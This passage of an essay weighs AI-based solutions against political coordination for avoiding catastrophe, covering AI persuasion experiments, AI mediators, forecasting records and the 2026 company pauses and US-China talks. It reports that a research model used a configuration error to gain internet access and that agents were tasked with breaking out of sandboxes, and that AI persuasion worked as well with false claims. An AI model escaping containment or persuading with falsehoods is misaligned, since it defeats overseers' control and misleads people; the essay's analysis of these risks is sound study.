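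The fourth experiment measured donations. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations that contained more factual claims were more persuasive, but inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People were also very poor at noticing when their partner said something false.

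When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A treaty that takes years to ratify and must then survive several elections would need longer-lasting support.

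A campaign against a treaty could use the same systems, since the AI in these experiments argued for whatever position the researchers gave it. If supporters and opponents used equally good systems and reached as many people, their efforts might roughly cancel out. But opponents have an advantage when every country has to ratify. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 90% chance of ratifying a treaty, which gives about a 35% chance that all ten ratify. Supporters use AI to raise the chance to 95% in nine of the countries, while opponents concentrate on the tenth and lower it to 50% there. The chance that all ten ratify falls to about 32%, despite the gains in the other nine. If the treaty could take effect without the tenth country, the supporters' campaign would have helped.

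Persuasion also needs much less trust than mediation. Rival governments have to agree on a mediator, but a campaign can start using a chatbot without asking its opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues point to some limits, such as the difficulty of getting unpaid people to spend 14 minutes in a political conversation. They also warn that even if both sides have equal access to the best systems, the companies that build them could gain power by deciding which positions the systems will argue for.

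That gives governments another reason to distrust an AI mediator, especially one built by a company in a rival country. People who used the Habermas Machine almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to change their minds. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who can't tell when a chatbot gives them false information might also not notice a mediator steering them.

### Promises that a machine enforces

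Neither a better mediator nor a more persuasive campaign would have solved North and South's second problem. Forethought suggests that AI might enforce parts of a treaty, which could help, at least in principle. North could put up a deposit that South would receive if North broke its promise. In the example, North would gain 80 − 65 = 15 by going to war next year, so a deposit worth more than 15 would give it a reason to keep the peace.

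Two countries don't need AI for this if they both trust a third country to hold the deposit. An AI system would help only if they trusted it more than any government. It would also have to remain outside North's control, because if North were strong enough to win the war, it might also be strong enough to take back the deposit or switch the system off.

A machine that made promises believable could also make threats believable. A government might build a system that would automatically cause terrible damage unless a rival gave in, and the rival might build one too. Forethought itself warns of such a race to extort opponents. It also fears that humanity could bind itself to choices before it is wise enough to make them, and that some coordination tools could help small groups take and keep power.

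### Whether this takes more advanced AI

Mediation by existing AI belongs to the political route, and the experiments suggest that much of the possible help could come from it. The Habermas Machine predicted people's rankings with a model that was small and dated by the standards of 2024. Tessler and colleagues report that this model still did better than a large, up-to-date one because they had trained it on rankings from real participants. The AI in the chip game could already outperform human traders, and the main obstacle was that people overrode it. People might eventually trust a more capable model, but they might also come to trust the present one as they gain experience with it.

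Forethought argues that people can often speed up a helpful application on their own, whereas delaying a dangerous one may need wide agreement. That is a good reason to build negotiation tools now. Building one is a best-shot problem, which a single capable group can solve, but the tool is no use until both sides accept it. Forethought recognises that adoption may need separate work, such as earning a reputation for trustworthiness and preparing institutions to use the tools. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), Micah Weinberg thinks democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation properly.

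A defender of the necessity argument could still claim that only a superintelligence could enforce promises between great powers. They would then have to explain why those powers would submit to it, and account for the risk that the race to build it starts the war that the superintelligence was supposed to prevent.

The earlier example with 1,000 futures gives a rough idea of how much existing AI could change the case for more advanced AI. There, politics succeeded with a probability of 0.6 when governments were willing to cooperate. Suppose AI mediators raise this to 0.75 but make no difference to unwilling governments. Politics then removes the danger in 26% of futures instead of about 22%. Building advanced AI as well would raise the total to about 43%, a gain of 17 percentage points rather than the previous 20, with the same 8% chance of a catastrophe.

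## Forecasts: how optimism about AI and pessimism about politics have fared

People who make the necessity argument seldom put numbers on their optimism about AI or their pessimism about politics, but they could defend both with a track record. Someone who has expected a lot from AI and little from governments, and has usually been right, has good reason to keep expecting the same. Calibration is the test of such a record. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens.

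### Progress on tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict how various threats to humanity would develop. Some were experts on the threats, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with unusually accurate records. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each AI question.

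| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% | Higher than expected |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% | Higher than expected |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | Higher than expected |
| When AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | July 2025 |
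| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide that machines filter from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

These four mistakes about AI were related, because language models that improve faster than expected tend to beat expectations on every test. Still, people who were more optimistic in 2022 than the typical expert turned out to be right.

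The same forecasters were much too optimistic about clean technology. Experts expected machines to filter sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. The lack of paying customers is part of the reason, and engineering problems may be too. AI has beaten forecasts, but a defender who hopes it will solve climate change is counting on it to help clean technologies that have fallen short of theirs.

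People who follow AI closely have done better at predicting it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Three-quarters also gave such machines more than a 10% chance of causing something as bad as human extinction. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

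| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
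| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of those who guessed too low on Cybench expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish scores that made their models look dangerous, so part of their error was about how companies would behave. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the best score to 24%, which made forecasting easier for people who answered later.

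In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier. They still disagree widely. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecast for a hard programming test was low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to reach at least 60% accuracy by 2030.

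Optimistic forecasts about AI's capabilities therefore have a good record, but mainly for test results. A computer can check an answer to a FrontierMath problem, and Epoch AI warns that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real research, with quick feedback and few things happening at once. Nobody can check a plan for preventing a war that way, and a government can't rerun a crisis to see whether another plan would have worked better. Good test scores also aren't evidence that AI is being adopted.

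Faster progress has also brought more danger, which a defender has to take into account. The forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025. Epoch AI counts this as having happened, because GPT-5.2 seems able to give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat.

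Short-term accuracy also doesn't show whose view of the distant future to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their estimates of risk by 2100.

### From a new model to widespread use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explain why AI that does well on tests may still take a long time to change the world. They distinguish between invention (developing new methods and capabilities), innovation (turning these into useful products) and diffusion (the spread of those products through society). Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model. Building the model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. On this view, generative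 AI has so far produced many inventions, some innovation and very little diffusion.

A flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, shows how a solution can exist without reaching the people who need it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the flaw while testing its own defences and warned that attackers could use it to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had already corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they didn't release a new version until later.

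People who expect AI to spread faster can cite revenue growth. Epoch AI estimates that the leading companies' annualised revenue (a year's income at the current rate) rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025. It also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful at the slower rate sceptics predict. The revenue figures suggest he may be underestimating their usefulness.

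Revenue is good evidence that customers will pay for AI, but weaker evidence of how much they gain from it. A company can also subscribe to a chatbot far more easily than a country can close its coal plants.

AI companies, however, can use their own models without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits using an automated evaluator, with no human input between rounds. Some of the designs were at least ten times better than published ones. If AI speeds up AI research in the same way, more capable and more dangerous models may arrive long before hospitals and power companies have adopted the current ones.

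Critics of the necessity argument who rely on Narayanan and Kapoor should also consider their view of the risk. In a passage that oliviahelens quotes in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue that people can remain in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right, AI's benefits may come slowly, but developing it is also less risky.

### Scoring pessimism about politics

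Pessimism about politics is harder to score. Schmidt predicted that the world would miss a specific target, but Hassabis attached no date or probability to his doubts about collective action. Epoch AI lists eleven survey questions, none about an AI law, pause or treaty. The Forecasting Research Institute's 38 resolved questions were about weapons, clean energy and AI progress.

The forecast about public concern is the closest thing in either record to a forecast about AI politics. The forecasters expected the share of Americans who saw technology as the country's biggest problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by only about half. They overestimated how many people would come to share their concern, which is some evidence for pessimism about politics. But this is only one question, and public concern can rise quite suddenly.

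Even if pessimists had given probabilities, their record would depend heavily on the choice of questions. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a pessimist gave a 5% chance to each of two events in 2026:

- A leading AI company pauses the training of its best models for safety reasons.
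- The United States and China sign a binding limit on AI.

OpenAI did pause, so the pessimist's 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, on that question. If the year ends without a binding limit, the 5% forecast on the other question scores 0.05², or 0.0025. The average is about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to both. But if the list had included ten more treaties that nobody signed, and the pessimist had given each a 5% chance, the average would have been about 0.08, which looks excellent.

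Forecasting that nothing will change usually works well over short periods. In the Forecasting Research Institute tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events. Over longer periods, small chances add up. If governments have a 5% chance of agreeing on a treaty each year, a pessimist will be right in most years, but the chance of agreement within twenty years is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

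### What companies and governments did in 2026

Events in the autumn of 2026 were a better test of political pessimism. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. The table separates what companies and governments promised from what they did, and shows which steps were binding.

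| Step | Progress by early December | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Ended on 1 October after 11 days | No |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Training due to start in January at the earliest | No |
| Six companies sign a White House accord | First deadlines on 31 December and 31 January | No |
| The United States and China agree on AI talks and a channel for reporting incidents | First talks in September, next round scheduled for 27 November | No limit on AI |
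| Trump and Xi agree that people must take part in major military decisions involving AI | No written text | No |
| The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips | Interim rule announced in November | Yes, under American law |

OpenAI paused frontier AI model training after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then repaired the weaknesses they found. OpenAI says it lost ground to its competitors by pausing. In an earlier review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified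 the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company will put off pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, by at least six weeks. According to Business Standard, it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that could make later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects will continue, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to areas such as safety and monitoring.

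Six weeks is much shorter than the roughly nine years that Bostrom's formula gives for a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year. At that rate, six more weeks would lower the risk to about 49.4%, though Anthropic's extra staff may lower it further.

These pauses show that companies in a race sometimes hold back. But each company acted alone and could restart when it chose, so the restraint wasn't mutual. According to UA.News, Amodei himself says that voluntary steps aren't enough and wants a federal law that would require testing and let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI's leaders have called for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones.

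The White House accord is still voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met government officials on 3 December and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by that January date. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have done these things, which they can't do with most statements about safety.

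The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Later that month they agreed to hold further talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue". United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gives 27 November as the date of the next round.

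Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work well, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

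Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI is even less definite. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in a television interview, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement after the talks included it. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

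That same week, the United States did take binding action. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. These limits restrict a rival's AI but leave American companies free to continue developing theirs.

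Trump's position is hard to predict from his statements. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations.

So far, pessimists have been wrong about what AI companies would do voluntarily but right about binding limits between great powers. Someone who settled their view of politics in 2022, when people were giving Grace their reasons for not slowing AI down, would not have foreseen how much company leaders could change their positions in four years, but would have been less surprised by how little the two governments had committed to.

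### The charge in reverse

Critics of AI can be guilty of the opposite asymmetry. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They have almost no hope of aligning it, or making it pursue the goals its makers intend. Bostrom describes their proposal as a worldwide treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity build it safely.

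A defender of AI could object that Yudkowsky and Soares judge alignment by what will probably go wrong, but judge the ban by what governments could do if they were determined enough. Their plan also relies on a promised technology for engineering a team of geniuses, which nobody has done yet.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that campaigners should speak openly about their worst fears. He has talked to elected officials since mid-2023 and often found them receptive. At one dinner, people raised the danger of AI-assisted terrorism, and an official replied that he was far more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. Soares thinks the issue seems more controversial than it is because countries haven't yet discussed it properly. He also admits that the officials who agree with him can't solve the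 problem unless many more in the United States and abroad join them, and that he and Yudkowsky aren't experts in politics.

This is some evidence that politicians can be persuaded, but it doesn't show that a worldwide ban is likely. Officials willing to discuss extinction with Soares are probably more sympathetic than most, and agreeing with him over dinner doesn't commit them to anything. Support has since become more public. VOA reports that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But she is one of 435 representatives, and the president opposes international regulation.

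Yudkowsky and Soares could defend judging alignment and a ban differently by arguing that governments can repair a treaty with loopholes, whereas nobody gets a second chance if the first superintelligence kills everyone. That is a fair reason, but governments can repair a loophole only if nobody has already used it to build a superintelligence. One violation can be enough to defeat a worldwide ban, and enforcement gets harder if cheaper computers allow more people to cheat.

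To meet the symmetry requirement, they would have to estimate the ban's chances the same way as an AI solution's. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments adopt the ban. If it then has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years (0.99^50). Suppose also that researchers have a 50% chance of making superintelligence safe in that time. The whole plan then has about a 3% chance of working (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5).

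A plan with a 3% chance of working may still be worth attempting. If humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving without the plan, and keeps that chance if the plan fails, trying raises the total to about 4%. For someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance anyway, the same plan adds only 1.5 percentage points, and a badly designed ban could easily do more harm than that.

Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore admit that a ban is unlikely and still recommend it, provided they are right that the alternative is almost hopeless. A defender of AI who thinks politics is almost hopeless can argue the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares then need strong evidence that alignment will almost certainly fail, and the defender of AI needs strong evidence that governments will.
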